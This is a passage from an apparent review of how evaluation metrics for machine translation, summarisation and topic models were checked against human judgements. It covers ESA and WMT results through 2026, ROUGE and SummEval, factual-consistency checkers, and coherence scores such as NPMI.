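MQM is slow and needs specialists, so WMT adopted a lighter method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Judges still mark errors as minor or major, but they don't sort them by type, and they set the final score themselves on a slider. The slider's guide points are 0 for "broken", 33 for "flawed", 66 for "good" and 100 for "perfect" (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Marking errors first is supposed to make judges read closely before they choose a score.

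The choice of method still affects what judges can detect. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces a more detailed scheme, RATE, and compares it with ESA on eight sets of translations from WMT's 2024 test. Seven of the eight were statistically indistinguishable on the competition's own ESA scores. When scores were computed from the marked errors instead, the competition's data formed four distinct groups, a new round of ESA formed five, and RATE separated all eight. Finer separation is only useful if the order is right, and the methods' rankings did not fully agree.

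In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) looked at the competition's judges more directly. They had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 tests, then checked how many of those errors other people had found.

| Who marked the translations | Share of experts' errors found | Share of experts' serious errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
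| Another expert | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Assessors without translation training, translations side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| Assessors without translation training, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| WMT's annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the WMT annotators, who worked under ESA, while the experts followed a scheme that also asks for very slight errors. But that difference can't easily explain why the annotators missed nearly three quarters of the serious errors. Of the errors they marked, 61.9% matched an expert's, a higher share than for any other group, so they seem to have been sparing rather than careless. A metric that finds a real error the annotators missed will be penalized when its scores are compared with theirs.

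### Metrics that learn from judges

Each round of human evaluation produced thousands of scored translations, and researchers began to train metrics on them. The most widely used is COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020). It uses a language model to turn the source sentence, the output and the reference each into a list of numbers, called a vector. It then compares the output's vector with the other two by multiplying and subtracting them number by number, and a small neural network turns the results into a score. Training adjusts both the network and the language model to bring the scores as close as possible to those that people gave. COMET-22, the version that WMT uses as a baseline, was trained mainly on direct assessments collected from 2017 to 2019.

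Such a metric can detect that "spare his sister any trouble" and "keep his sister out of trouble" mean nearly the same, which BLEU can't. A variant called CometKiwi compares the output only with the source, without a reference.

Google's MetricX applies the same idea with a larger model. Google trained the 2025 version on judgements that WMT collected between 2015 and 2023, first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Each training example is labelled with its kind of score because the two kinds mean different things.

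In 2022 WMT tested these metrics against professional MQM scores in three language pairs. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU". Given two systems, MetricX picked the one the professionals preferred 85.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for COMET-22, 73.4% for chrF and 70.8% for BLEU. chrF works like BLEU but counts sequences of characters instead of words. The trained metrics were also more reliable across different kinds of text. BLEU was still informative, since it beat the 50% expected by chance, but a better metric was freely available.

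Kocmi and Federmann (2023) soon found that training on human scores was not necessary. Their method, GEMBA, prompts a general-purpose language model to rate a translation. With GPT-4, it chose the better system in 89.8% of pairs on the 2022 data. This was an early success for model judges. Translation was convenient for testing them because researchers could compare the results with years of careful human scores.

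Unlike BLEU, trained metrics learn from past judgements of quality, so they can fail on languages, subjects or kinds of system that those judgements did not cover. Almaghout and colleagues name this as one of the main limitations of trained metrics. In 2022 the test material was still much like the training material, with single sentences in language pairs that WMT had covered for years.

### The old metrics recover in 2025

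In the 2025 test, Lavie and colleagues scored 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, including English to Maasai and English to Bhojpuri. The texts were whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, and the organisers used a program to select difficult ones. Judges used ESA for 14 of the pairs and MQM for the other two.

The table gives average results for the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figure measures how well a metric agrees with the judges about which of two systems is better, taking into account how certain the difference is. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that a metric orders as the judges did, including ties.

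| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word vectors | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
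| MetricX-25 | Trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Control that sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best metric for comparing systems, but at segment level it did worse than chrF, BLEU and even a control metric that did not use the source text. Three years after the advice to stop using BLEU, BLEU and chrF also beat COMET-22 and MetricX-25 at both system and segment level.

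Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the strength of the old metrics and could not fully explain it. They suggested that harder and longer texts, fewer passages and a wider range of languages might all have contributed. They also checked whether their system-level measure had caused the result by replacing it with the one from 2022. The results barely changed, with chrF at 0.783 and COMET-22 at 0.701.

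Some of the translation systems had been tuned to score well on metrics. Leaving them out raised COMET-22's system-level result from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's stayed the same. Much of the trained metrics' disadvantage at system level therefore seems to have come from this tuning. Even without those systems, the trained metrics were slightly behind chrF, whereas in 2022 they had been about ten points ahead.

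References may account for part of the rest. BLEU and chrF compare the output with a professional's translation, whereas GPT-4.1 was given only the source and the output. When TASER was given the reference as well, its segment-level score rose from 0.499 to 0.549, close to chrF's. MetricX-25 also did better with a reference. For a difficult paragraph in a less common language, a good human translation may help a metric more than a better general understanding of text does. The choice of passages may also have favoured chrF, because the organisers used it to measure how much the systems' translations differed and kept the half that differed most for human judging.

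Some of the language models' poor segment scores probably come from rounding. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score because it sees only the source. It can be right only when the human judges also tied, so its score of 0.193 implies that they tied on about a fifth of the pairs. A metric that ordered translations at random, without ties, would be right on half of the remaining pairs and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored only 0.352, which is surprisingly low given how well it compared whole systems. It probably gave many competing translations the same round number, which counts as a mistake unless the human judges tied too. GPT-4.1 scored above the random level but may have lost points in the same way.

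Finding the errors themselves was harder for every metric. Almaghout and colleagues note that the best metrics in 2025 scored 9% to 13% on how well the characters they marked matched those marked by the judges, while a second human judge scored 47%. In their own tests on older data, language models came close to human agreement on major errors but fell far below it on minor ones. They expect this gap to matter more over time, because the best translation systems now differ mostly in their minor errors.

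*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the human evaluation, professional translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. A metric that treats a human translation as the ideal may therefore penalise output that judges like at least as much.

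### People judge every system again

Until 2025 the WMT organisers used metrics to decide which systems people would judge. They also published an automatic ranking before the human results were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and that the human ranking would replace it. The warning was justified, since the system that led the automatic ranking for all but one language pair did considerably worse with the human judges.

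For 2026 the organisers dropped both practices. Kocmi (2026) announced in March, in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, that people would judge every system, with no prior selection by metrics. The full plan from WMT (2026) made an exception for obviously broken systems and ruled out a preliminary automatic ranking. To keep the cost down, the organisers planned to sample adaptively. As the judges' scores made it clear that a system was weak, judges would see less and less of its output.

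The new method, contrastive ESA, also changed the judges' task. A judge sees three translations at once, marks the errors in each and scores each from 0 to 100. Popov and colleagues' results support the change, because assessors who saw translations side by side found more of the errors that experts had identified than those who saw one at a time. Almaghout and colleagues also cite a study in which judges who marked two translations together agreed with each other more than those who marked them separately.

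Human judges marked 561,481 errors across 102,060 items from 48 systems, according to an analysis of the released data in *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026). That is about 5.5 errors per item, and the judges called almost half of them major. Judges who have the time and the means to find errors evidently still find them in current systems' translations of hard texts. In the October conference programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the findings paper has the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

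For 2026, WMT's references were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected, instead of translations that professionals had written from scratch. This saves money, and the 2025 results suggest that the quality may be no worse. But it could favour systems whose style resembles that of the system that produced the reference.

The metrics took their yearly test against the new human scores. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reprints results for the eight language pairs that the organisers treated as priorities:

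| Metric | System level | Segment level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts parts of words | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL, a larger trained metric | 0.822 | 0.540 |

Prompted language models now led at both levels, without using references. The segment-level figures are not comparable with those of 2025, because the organisers switched to a measure that correlates differences between scores. This measure should penalise a judge less for giving round numbers, so the improvement may come partly from the measure as well as from newer models and more careful human scores. The lead was much wider for single passages than for whole systems, where chrF was only 0.034 behind. The trained metrics again scored below chrF at system level,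 repeating their poor result of 2025.

A metric can do well without using the largest models. The subtitle of the 2026 findings paper on metrics is "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) had already found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters compare systems better than earlier trained metrics. Such models can run on a laboratory's own computers, which matters for confidential documents. A model with public weights will also still be available in the same form years later.

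Several teams now report that automatic judges match people, but the comparisons need careful reading. The Hunyuan team had ten annotators, all English majors, score 651 translations, and ran its own model-based metric, TransRubric, ten times on each. The standard deviation of scores for the same translation was 15.6 points among the annotators and 3.3 points among the runs. The team concludes that TransRubric is far more consistent, but the first figure compares ten different people, while the second compares repeated runs of the same two models, which could repeat the same mistake every time. Comparing accuracy is more informative. TransRubric agreed with experts' preferences on 59.9% of pairs, better than seven of the ten annotators, who averaged 54.7%. The experts formed their preferences by revising the annotators' own scores, which should have favoured the annotators.

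Popov and colleagues obtained a similar result with specialists. Their best automatic evaluator, which combines the answers of three language models, found 60.3% of the errors that the experts had marked, while another expert found 46.8%. The evaluator also cost about a twentieth as much. But it was less reliable at picking which of two translations had fewer and less serious errors, choosing correctly 69.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the other expert.

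Averages over ordinary text can also hide failures on the passages that readers care about most. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) examines the subtitles of five Soviet comedies, focusing on 71 lines that Russian speakers still quote. In one, a kindly kindergarten director introduces himself as the wolf in a mock-menacing rhymed couplet. Language models nearly always translated it accurately but without the rhyme, which loses the joke. Metrics that use no reference translation did not track human judgements of these lines, even when they scored the lines alone, and a language model that judged the whole text did no better. An automatic version of error marking did track the human judgements, once people had identified the lines, checked an explanation of what made each one hard to translate, and approved a reference translation.

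## Summarisation: from marking content by hand to ROUGE and after

Unlike a translator, who has to keep everything in the original, a summariser has to leave most of it out, and people disagree about what. Sai and colleagues give an example from a news article about West Berkshire Council. The reference summary is about an academy the council is setting up to train health professionals. Another summary is about the council's plan to cut the wait for mental health care from 12 months to less than a week. Both are accurate and a reader might want either, but they share only five words. A third summary, which wrongly describes the academy as for sale, shares six words with the reference.

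### Marking content by hand

In 2001 NIST began a series of evaluations called the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (Lin and Hovy, 2002) describes the first one. Systems wrote 100-word summaries of single documents, and summaries of 50 to 400 words for sets of about ten documents on one subject. A NIST assessor wrote an ideal summary of each document or set. For each sentence of the ideal summary, the assessor marked the sentences in a system's summary that shared content with it and judged whether they expressed all, most, some, hardly any or none of that sentence's content. Assessors graded grammar and organisation separately.

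Lin and Hovy turned these marks into a score by counting "all" as 1, "most" as 3/4, "some" as 1/2, "hardly any" as 1/4 and "none" as 0, and averaging over the sentences of the ideal summary. If a system's summary expressed all of one sentence, some of another, hardly any of a third and none of a fourth, it would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.44.

The marks were hard to choose. The ideal summary of one earthquake report gave between 3,000 and 5,000 deaths, while the system's summary had "thousands" feared dead. An assessor could count that as all of the content or only most of it. Assessors were also inconsistent. Most systems copied sentences from the documents, so the same sentence often appeared in several summaries. It should have received the same mark each time, but in 18% of the 5,921 judgements on single documents it did not.

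Disagreement between writers was a bigger problem. NIST had other people summarise the same documents, and their summaries covered only about 40% of the ideal summary's content for single documents and 29% for sets of documents. People did much better than the systems on sets, where the best system covered about 19%. But a competent writer could lose 70% of the marks just by choosing different content from the assessor, so Lin and Hovy concluded that one reference summary was not enough.

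### The Pyramid method

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau proposed a solution that treats disagreement between writers as information about what matters. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) explains it in detail. Several people summarise the same documents, and annotators look for pieces of information that recur in the summaries, even when the wording differs. Each piece is a content unit, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, six people summarised reports about a car executive suspected of industrial espionage. All six mentioned that he had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so this unit has a weight of 6. Only three mentioned that he left in March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3.

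An annotator then finds the content units in a system's summary and adds up their weights. The score is

pyramid score = total weight of the summary's units ÷ highest total possible with the same number of units

Suppose four people have written summaries. Two units appear in all four summaries, four units appear in three, and many others appear in one or two. The best summary with four units has both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. There are six ways to choose those two, so six summaries with different content would all get full marks. If a system's summary has units of weight 4, 3 and 1, and one unit that no person mentioned, its total is 8 and its score is 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57.

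This version favours short, safe summaries, since a summary with only one unit of weight 4 would score 1.0. A modified version divides by the highest possible total for a summary with the average number of units in the human summaries. If that average is six, the highest total is 20 and the system scores 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. At DUC 2005 the modified score separated the systems better and agreed more closely with other human judgements. Annotators also had less work, because they no longer had to divide up the parts of a summary that matched nothing in the pyramid.

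The method still needs several writers for every set of documents and an annotator for every system summary. It also assumes the writers are equally good, and it measures only the choice of content. A false statement gets a weight of zero, the same as a true but minor detail that no writer included.

### How ROUGE works

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimates that even the simpler marking done at DUC would need over 3,000 hours of human work in a large evaluation.

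BLEU was an obvious candidate to replace marking by hand, but it did not transfer well to summarisation. On the 2001 summaries of document sets, Lin and Hovy found that BLEU's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.67 with the assessors' ranking, while counting how many of the ideal summary's content words appeared in the system's summary gave 0.98. They confirmed the pattern in a larger study, *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003). One likely reason is that BLEU measures precision, while the assessors marked how much of the reference the output covered.

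ROUGE measures that coverage, which is called recall. Its basic version counts n-grams, as BLEU does, but divides by the number in the reference:

ROUGE-N = n-grams in the reference that also occur in the summary ÷ n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. When there are several references, the program compares the summary with each one and uses the highest score.

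ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If the reference has *m* words and the summary has *n*, then

R = LCS ÷ m and P = LCS ÷ n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

The number β controls how much recall (R) counts compared with precision (P). The two count equally when β = 1, but DUC set β so large that only recall mattered.

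In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both have a ROUGE-2 score of 1/3, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. With β = 1, the ROUGE-L score is 3/4 for the accurate summary and 2/4 for the reversed one, because only the accurate one keeps "police" before "the gunman".

Measuring word order does not help when a summary reverses a fact by leaving out one word. Suppose the reference is "The minister said the school will not close", which has eight words and seven pairs of adjacent words. The scores below are recall.

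| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The minister said the school will close | 7/8 = 0.88 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| The school is staying open, according to the minister | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The false summary scores far higher than the true one on all three versions.

### How Lin validated it

Lin compared 17 versions of ROUGE with the assessors' scores from three years of DUC. For 100-word summaries of single documents, ROUGE-2 with one reference correlated with the assessors' scores at 0.84 in 2001 and 0.99 in 2002. For 100-word summaries of document sets, the correlation was 0.55 in 2001, 0.83 in 2002 and 0.69 in 2003. Extra references raised these to 0.59, 0.88 and 0.79. Lin considered the problem of evaluating summaries of document sets unsolved and suspected that assessors had judged too few of them, about 30 per system in two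 of the three years.

These are system-level correlations, each based on 10 to 18 systems. The assessors' scores measured how much of one reference summary a system had covered, so the correlations show only that ROUGE was a good substitute for people comparing a summary with a reference. Lin did not test whether ROUGE agreed with readers about which summary was more accurate or better written, but researchers later used it to measure overall quality.

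### How the validation aged

By the late 2010s most summarisation systems were neural networks, and many were trained on CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles. Its reference summaries are the bullet points that the news sites published with the articles. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) tested whether metrics still agreed with people on such systems. They took 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 articles. Three experts, who had written about summarisation, and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for four qualities: coherence, consistency (whether the article supports everything in the summary), fluency and relevance (whether the summary picks out what is important).

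The table shows how closely several scores agree with the experts at the system level, measured with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of system pairs that a metric orders as the experts do, minus the share it orders the other way. A tau of 0.25 means the metric orders about 62% of the pairs as the experts do. Each metric had 11 references per article.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
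| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore, which compares word vectors | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The last row measures the length of the passages a system copies from the article, not the quality of its summary, yet it tracked consistency better than any of the metrics in the table. A system that copies whole sentences rarely gets a fact wrong, so Fabbri and colleagues suggest that ROUGE did well on consistency because most of the systems copied a lot. If so, this agreement would not carry over to systems that use their own words.

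The references were also poor. Experts gave them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while a program that copied the first three sentences of each article got 4.16 and 4.14. Some references contained advertising for other pages, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

SummEval also raised the question of whose judgement a metric should match. Fabbri and colleagues compared the experts' average scores with the crowdworkers' and found almost no correlation. It ranged from 0.006 to 0.072, depending on the quality, according to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026). One summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since it was badly written but accurate. The crowdworkers, who tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, gave it 2.8 and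 3.2.

The experts are probably the better standard, but their final agreement overstates how well they agreed independently. Their alpha was only 0.41 at first, below the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they reviewed their largest differences and could see each other's scores. For *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022), Kasai took 50 summaries on which the panels differed sharply and judged each one, in shuffled order, as good or bad. Kasai called 22 of the 25 summaries that the experts had rated much higher good, and none of the 25 that the crowdworkers had rated much higher. This supports the experts, although it is the opinion of one person who was also running the study.

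### Close contests and a new kind of system

Tests like SummEval include both weak and strong systems, but a researcher usually wants to know whether a new system beats the best existing one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller groups of the systems that people had rated highest. On two collections, agreement with people fell as the group shrank, and some correlations became negative. But ROUGE's agreement with people improved among the best systems that copy sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles, and ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human ratings for systems that write their own sentences.

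In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) selected pairs of systems by how close their ROUGE scores were. They found that papers typically reported an improvement of about 0.5 points out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Over all pairs, ROUGE's tau with human judgements was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on a similar dataset, REALSumm. For pairs no more than 0.5 points apart, it was only 0.08 and 0.0. Most of ROUGE's agreement with human judgements therefore came from pairs with larger score differences, which are easier to rank.

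The near-zero figures are uncertain because only about 24 pairs in SummEval were that close, and with 100 rated articles per system, the human rankings may be wrong about systems of similar quality. Deutsch and colleagues also point out that using ROUGE could still move a field in the right direction over time, since large differences in score usually reflect better summaries, even if many small differences do not.

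Large differences in metric scores stopped being reliable when the systems changed again. In 2022 researchers could ask GPT-3 in plain English for a summary, without training it on any collection of reference summaries. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared GPT-3 with BRIO, a leading system trained on such collections, and T0, a smaller model whose training had included some of them. For each of 200 new articles, three crowdworkers picked the best and worst summaries by whatever standard they would apply when browsing the web.

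| System | Best, CNN articles | Worst, CNN articles | Best, BBC articles | Worst, BBC articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

ROUGE gave the opposite result. On older CNN articles with reference summaries, BRIO's ROUGE-L score was 31.4 and GPT-3's was 24.7. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles, the scores were 41.0 and 20.6. Researchers had considered a gap of five points large enough to trust.

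The readers' ratings and the metric's scores came from different articles, but that can hardly explain such a consistent reversal. BRIO had learned to write like the references and GPT-3 had not, just as Systran had not learned the wording of the references that BLEU used. GPT-3 clearly won on average, but the readers often disagreed about individual articles, and all three chose its summary as the best for fewer than 30% of them.

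Newer comparisons give little reason to expect metrics to agree better with people. *References Matter* (2025) compared metric scores with human judgments of individual summaries in SummEval and in GUMSum, which includes summaries by recent language models. Correlations were weak or absent in both datasets, and generally lower in GUMSum. The datasets differ in other ways too, so better systems may not be the only cause. When the study compared whole systems in SummEval, adding reference summaries usually improved agreement. With only one reference, BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, typically did worse than ROUGE.

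### The case for keeping ROUGE

Researchers kept using ROUGE partly because it costs almost nothing to run and its formula doesn't change, so they can compare a new system's score with scores published ten years earlier. Kasai and colleagues think the old metrics survive mainly because people who build systems value consistent and accessible evaluation over long periods. A model judge can't offer that if its provider updates or withdraws it.

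The comparisons are less exact than they look, because ROUGE has many settings and scores computed with different settings are not comparable. Even when the formula is fixed, the same score can mean different things for different kinds of system, as the GPT-3 results showed.

Kasai and colleagues proposed leaderboards that can switch to a better metric and still compare new systems with old ones. The leaderboards store every system's outputs, so a program can rescore the old systems when somebody submits a better metric. Each leaderboard ranks metrics by their agreement with expert judgements and uses the best one to rank the systems. This works only if researchers submit their outputs and experts keep judging new ones.

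### Checking facts against the source

None of these changes would solve the problem of the school that will not close, because a reference can be used to check a statement only if it happens to cover the same point. The statement can instead be checked against the article. Such checks became urgent once systems began to write their own sentences, and Fabbri and colleagues cite research that found invented facts in up to 30% of generated summaries.

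An automatic checker can split the summary into separate claims, test each against the article and report the share that the article supports. Suppose a system writes that West Berkshire Council "has opened a health academy, which has cut waiting times". This contains three claims:

1. The council is responsible for a health academy. The article supports this.
2. The academy has opened. The article does not support this, because the council is still setting it up.
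3. Waiting times have fallen. The article does not support this either, because the council only hopes to reduce them.

The summary would score 1/3, although every topic in it comes from the article.

Many checkers test a claim with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Others turn the claim into a question, such as "Has the academy opened?", answer it from the article and compare the answer with the claim. Some judge the whole summary at once instead of splitting it into claims, which is simpler but doesn't show where the error is.

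A consistency checker can replace only part of a human reader's work, because it doesn't judge whether a summary covers the article's main points. SummEval's experts gave 4.98 out of 5 for consistency to a program that copied the first three sentences of each article, so a perfect checker would also give it nearly full marks.

The factual checkers available in 2022 also failed on GPT-3's summaries. Goyal and colleagues tried five of them, and none matched readers' ranking of the three systems on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On CNN articles, an entailment checker called DAE gave BRIO 0.76 and GPT-3 0.67, although the researchers rarely found a factual error when they read GPT-3's summaries. On XSum, which uses BBC articles, it gave BRIO 0.30 and GPT-3 0.64, which fits readers' complaints that BRIO's summaries were misleading. The scores roughly followed how much each system copied, as GPT-3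 copied less than BRIO from CNN articles and more from BBC ones.

Goyal and colleagues attribute this to how researchers developed the checkers. Some checkers learned from reference summaries as examples of accurate text, and researchers had tested all of them only on older kinds of system. The evidence is limited because readers chose the summaries they preferred, not the most accurate ones, and Goyal and colleagues published no count of GPT-3's errors. Even so, checkers that penalise rewording are poorly suited to systems that do it well.

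Entailment was still in use in 2026, when Yotkova and colleagues built their metric for short answers on it. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate consistency. When Narayanan tried this on SummEval, a 32-billion-parameter model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' average, while one expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the other two. The experts' figure is inflated because they had seen each other's scores, but the gap is wide. The test was also easy in one respect, because the summaries came from systems published between 2017 and 2019, most of which copied heavily from the article.

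## Topic models: from likelihood to human tests to coherence scores

BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a text that a person wrote. Researchers can't do this with a topic model, because nobody knows in advance which themes a large collection of documents ought to contain. Given thousands of summaries of US bills, a topic model might produce one list of words that begins "doctor, medicine, health, patient" and another that begins "tax, credit, income". Each list is a topic, made up of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The model also estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic, but it doesn't name the topics, so a list is only useful for research if people can make sense of it. A political scientist, for instance, has to recognise the first list as health care before using it to find out whether politicians talk more about health care after a drug company gives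 them money.

### Predicting unseen documents

For the first standard measure of topic models, researchers fit a model to most of a document collection and calculate, without human readers, how well it predicts the words in the remaining documents.

Suppose a held-back bill is 70% health topic and 30% tax topic. If "patient" has a probability of 2% in the health topic and zero in the tax topic, the model gives it a probability of 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4% in this bill. The product of these probabilities over all the words is the held-out likelihood. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which for *n* words is

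perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns two words probabilities of 1/100 and 1/10,000, its perplexity on them is 1,000, as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity takes little computation and works for any number of topics. But it measures only how well a model predicts words, and a model can do that well without producing lists that people understand.

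### Finding the word that does not belong

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reading Tea Leaves* that most topic-model papers showed a few sample topics or just asserted that the topics made sense. They tested whether topics made sense by giving crowdworkers two tasks.

In word intrusion, a worker sees six words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the intruder is a word that is improbable in that topic but prominent in another. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick "apple", because the other words are animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. A topic's score is the share of workers who find the intruder. One topic from the *New York Times* contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". It scored badly because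 seven out of eight workers picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words and not the intruder.

Topic intrusion tests whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. A worker reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics with the most weight in that document, according to the model, and the worker has to find the fourth, which has little weight. The score is

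topic log odds = log(weight of the true intruder ÷ weight of the topic the worker chose)

averaged over the workers. A worker who finds the intruder gets log 1 = 0, the best possible score. If the intruder has a weight of 1% and the worker picks a topic with a weight of 20%, the score is log 0.05, or about −3. A Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, was easy. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, was among the hardest.

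Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. One was latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most influential topic model, which treats every document as a mixture of topics. Another, the correlated topic model, extends LDA by allowing for topics that often occur together. Eight workers did each task.

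The correlated model usually predicted unseen text best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its likelihood corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,615, compared with 1,680 for LDA. Yet it scored worst on the workers' tests, while LDA usually scored best on word intrusion. Workers tended to find fewer intruders in models with better likelihood.

The word intrusion test may have underrated the correlated model's topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that the intruders for this model may sometimes have come from a closely related topic, which would make them harder to spot. The study also compared only nine models on each collection. It shows that researchers can't assume a more predictive model has clearer topics, but it is weaker evidence that better prediction generally makes topics less clear.

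### Coherence scores

Researchers would have had to repeat these tests for every new model, so they looked for an automatic substitute. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (2010), Newman, Lau and colleagues took inspiration from BLEU and ROUGE. They had nine people rate 237 topics from news articles and books on a three-point scale. All nine gave the top rating to a word list that began "space, earth, moon, science, scientist" and the lowest to one that began "king, bond, berry, bill, ray".

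The team then tried 15 automatic scores. The most consistent one uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. A program slides a ten-word window over all of English Wikipedia and counts the windows that contain each word and the windows that contain both. A topic's score is the median PMI over all pairs of words in the topic. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings for news and 0.74 for books. That is nearly as good as the average rater, whose correlation with the other raters was 0.79 for news and 0.82 for books.

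Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, improved the score by normalising it. For two words *a* and *b*, normalised PMI is

NPMI = log(P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))) ÷ −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of windows that contain *a*, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose that each word occurs in 1% of windows and that they occur together in 0.2%. By chance they would occur together in only 0.01%, so they co-occur 20 times as often as expected. Dividing the logarithm of 20 (about 3.0) by −log 0.002 (about 6.2) gives an NPMI of 0.48. A pair scores 0 if its words co-occur only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they never occur apart. A topic's coherence is the average or sum of the scores for all its word pairs, so a topic with ten words has 45 scores to combine.

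Without the normalisation, rare words can dominate the score. Two words that always occur together have a PMI of 4.6 if they appear in 1% of windows, but 11.5 if they appear in 0.001%.

Lau and colleagues collected new human ratings for the topics from the 2009 study. They also built a program that does the word intrusion task using similar statistics. The table shows how well the automated results correlate with human judgments when the word counts come from the same kind of text as the topics.

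| What they compared | Wikipedia topics | News topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PMI and human ratings, averaged for each model | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| NPMI and human ratings, averaged for each model | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Automatic (NPMI) and human word intrusion, averaged for each model | 0.94 | 0.83 |
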